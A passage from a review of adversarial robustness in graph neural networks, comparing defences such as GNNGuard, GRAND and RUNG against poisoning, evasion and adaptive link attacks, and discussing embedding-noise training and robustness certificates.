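The benchmark corrects a bias in how researchers choose these nodes. The usual selection, introduced with Nettack, depends on the model's confidence and may include few well-connected nodes. Ngo and colleagues added the ten correctly classified nodes with the most links and the ten with the fewest. On the three citation networks, even undefended models misclassified only 5% to 28% of the best-connected nodes after poisoning. Ngo and colleagues suggest future defences should concentrate on nodes with few links, which is the opposite of what a uniform noise budget does.

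GNNGuard was the strongest defence on the citation networks, followed by GRAND. When six established evasion attacks changed one link or feature in Cora, an ordinary GCN misclassified 26% to 32% of the targeted nodes, while GNNGuard misclassified only 7% to 8%. On graphs whose links often join nodes of different classes, a newer defence called RUNG did best. GNNGuard had a misclassification rate of zero on one of these graphs, Chameleon, but only because it had removed every link.

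These rankings describe protection against attackers who do not know the defence. The benchmark includes one attack, PR-BCD, that can compute its gradients on the defended model, and this made little difference. But Ngo and colleagues excluded attacks designed around each defence from the benchmark. Mujkanovic and colleagues had to change how GNNGuard filters links during their attack, because the filter otherwise hides the gradients of the links it removes. Some defences kept a clear advantage under these adaptive attacks, but GNNGuard did not.

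The established attacks may also be weak tests of defended models. Ngo and colleagues included a simple attack that uses no gradients and chooses links based on each node's features and number of links. Against defended models on the citation networks, it was the most damaging attack in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. On a larger network of about 169,000 papers, only three of the seven attacks finished within the 120-hour limit.

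### Adaptive tests and certificates for embedding noise

The papers that introduced LAT-GCN, PerturbEmbedding and worst-case noise for DeepWalk describe no adaptive attack on links. DeepWalk with noise was tested only on clean graphs, while the other two were tested against attacks such as Nettack and Metattack. The evaluations by Mujkanovic and colleagues and by Gosch and colleagues do not include an adaptive link attack on these methods either, though such a test may exist elsewhere.

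In recommendation research, CLeaR, an attack built to exploit contrastive recommenders, succeeded against XSimGCL, but XSimGCL uses random rather than worst-case noise and is not meant as a defence. PamaCF's results against fake users are the best evidence that worst-case embedding noise can help against changes to a graph, but they do not show what an attacker who knew about the noise could do.

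None of these methods has a certificate against changed links either. NoisyGNN's bound does not identify any prediction that must stay correct. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) links a GCN's expected robustness to how close its weight matrices are to orthonormal. The singular values of an orthonormal matrix all equal 1, so this result resembles LAT-GCN's penalty on the largest singular value, but the method based on it, GCORN, mainly addresses attacks on node features.

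Both gaps would be fairly easy to fill. Sparse smoothing works with any model, so researchers could compute certificates for a GCN trained with embedding noise without developing new theory. A first test for DeepWalk could retrain it with embedding noise on graphs poisoned by Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack. An adaptive version of the attack would also have to predict how the noise changes the embeddings.

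The argument for using embedding noise without testing it against graph attacks is that it takes little compute and often improves accuracy on clean graphs, as it did in LAT-GCN and PerturbEmbedding. If the aim is regularisation, as it was for Miyato and colleagues, the method does not need to resist attacks, and tests on clean data are the right ones.

Hidden-layer noise has less of an advantage over training on changed links than it did in 2019. Jin and Zhang chose it because attacks on links were too slow to repeat during training. LR-BCD still takes 20 attack steps for each training step, but each pass over the network of about 169,000 papers took Gosch and colleagues roughly 10 seconds. Their training also had little effect on GPRGNN's clean accuracy on the citation networks, which fell by 0.5 points on Citeseer and rose by 0.6 on Cora and 1.7 on PubMed. But it fell by 2.2 points on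 Squirrel, where linked pages often belong to different classes.
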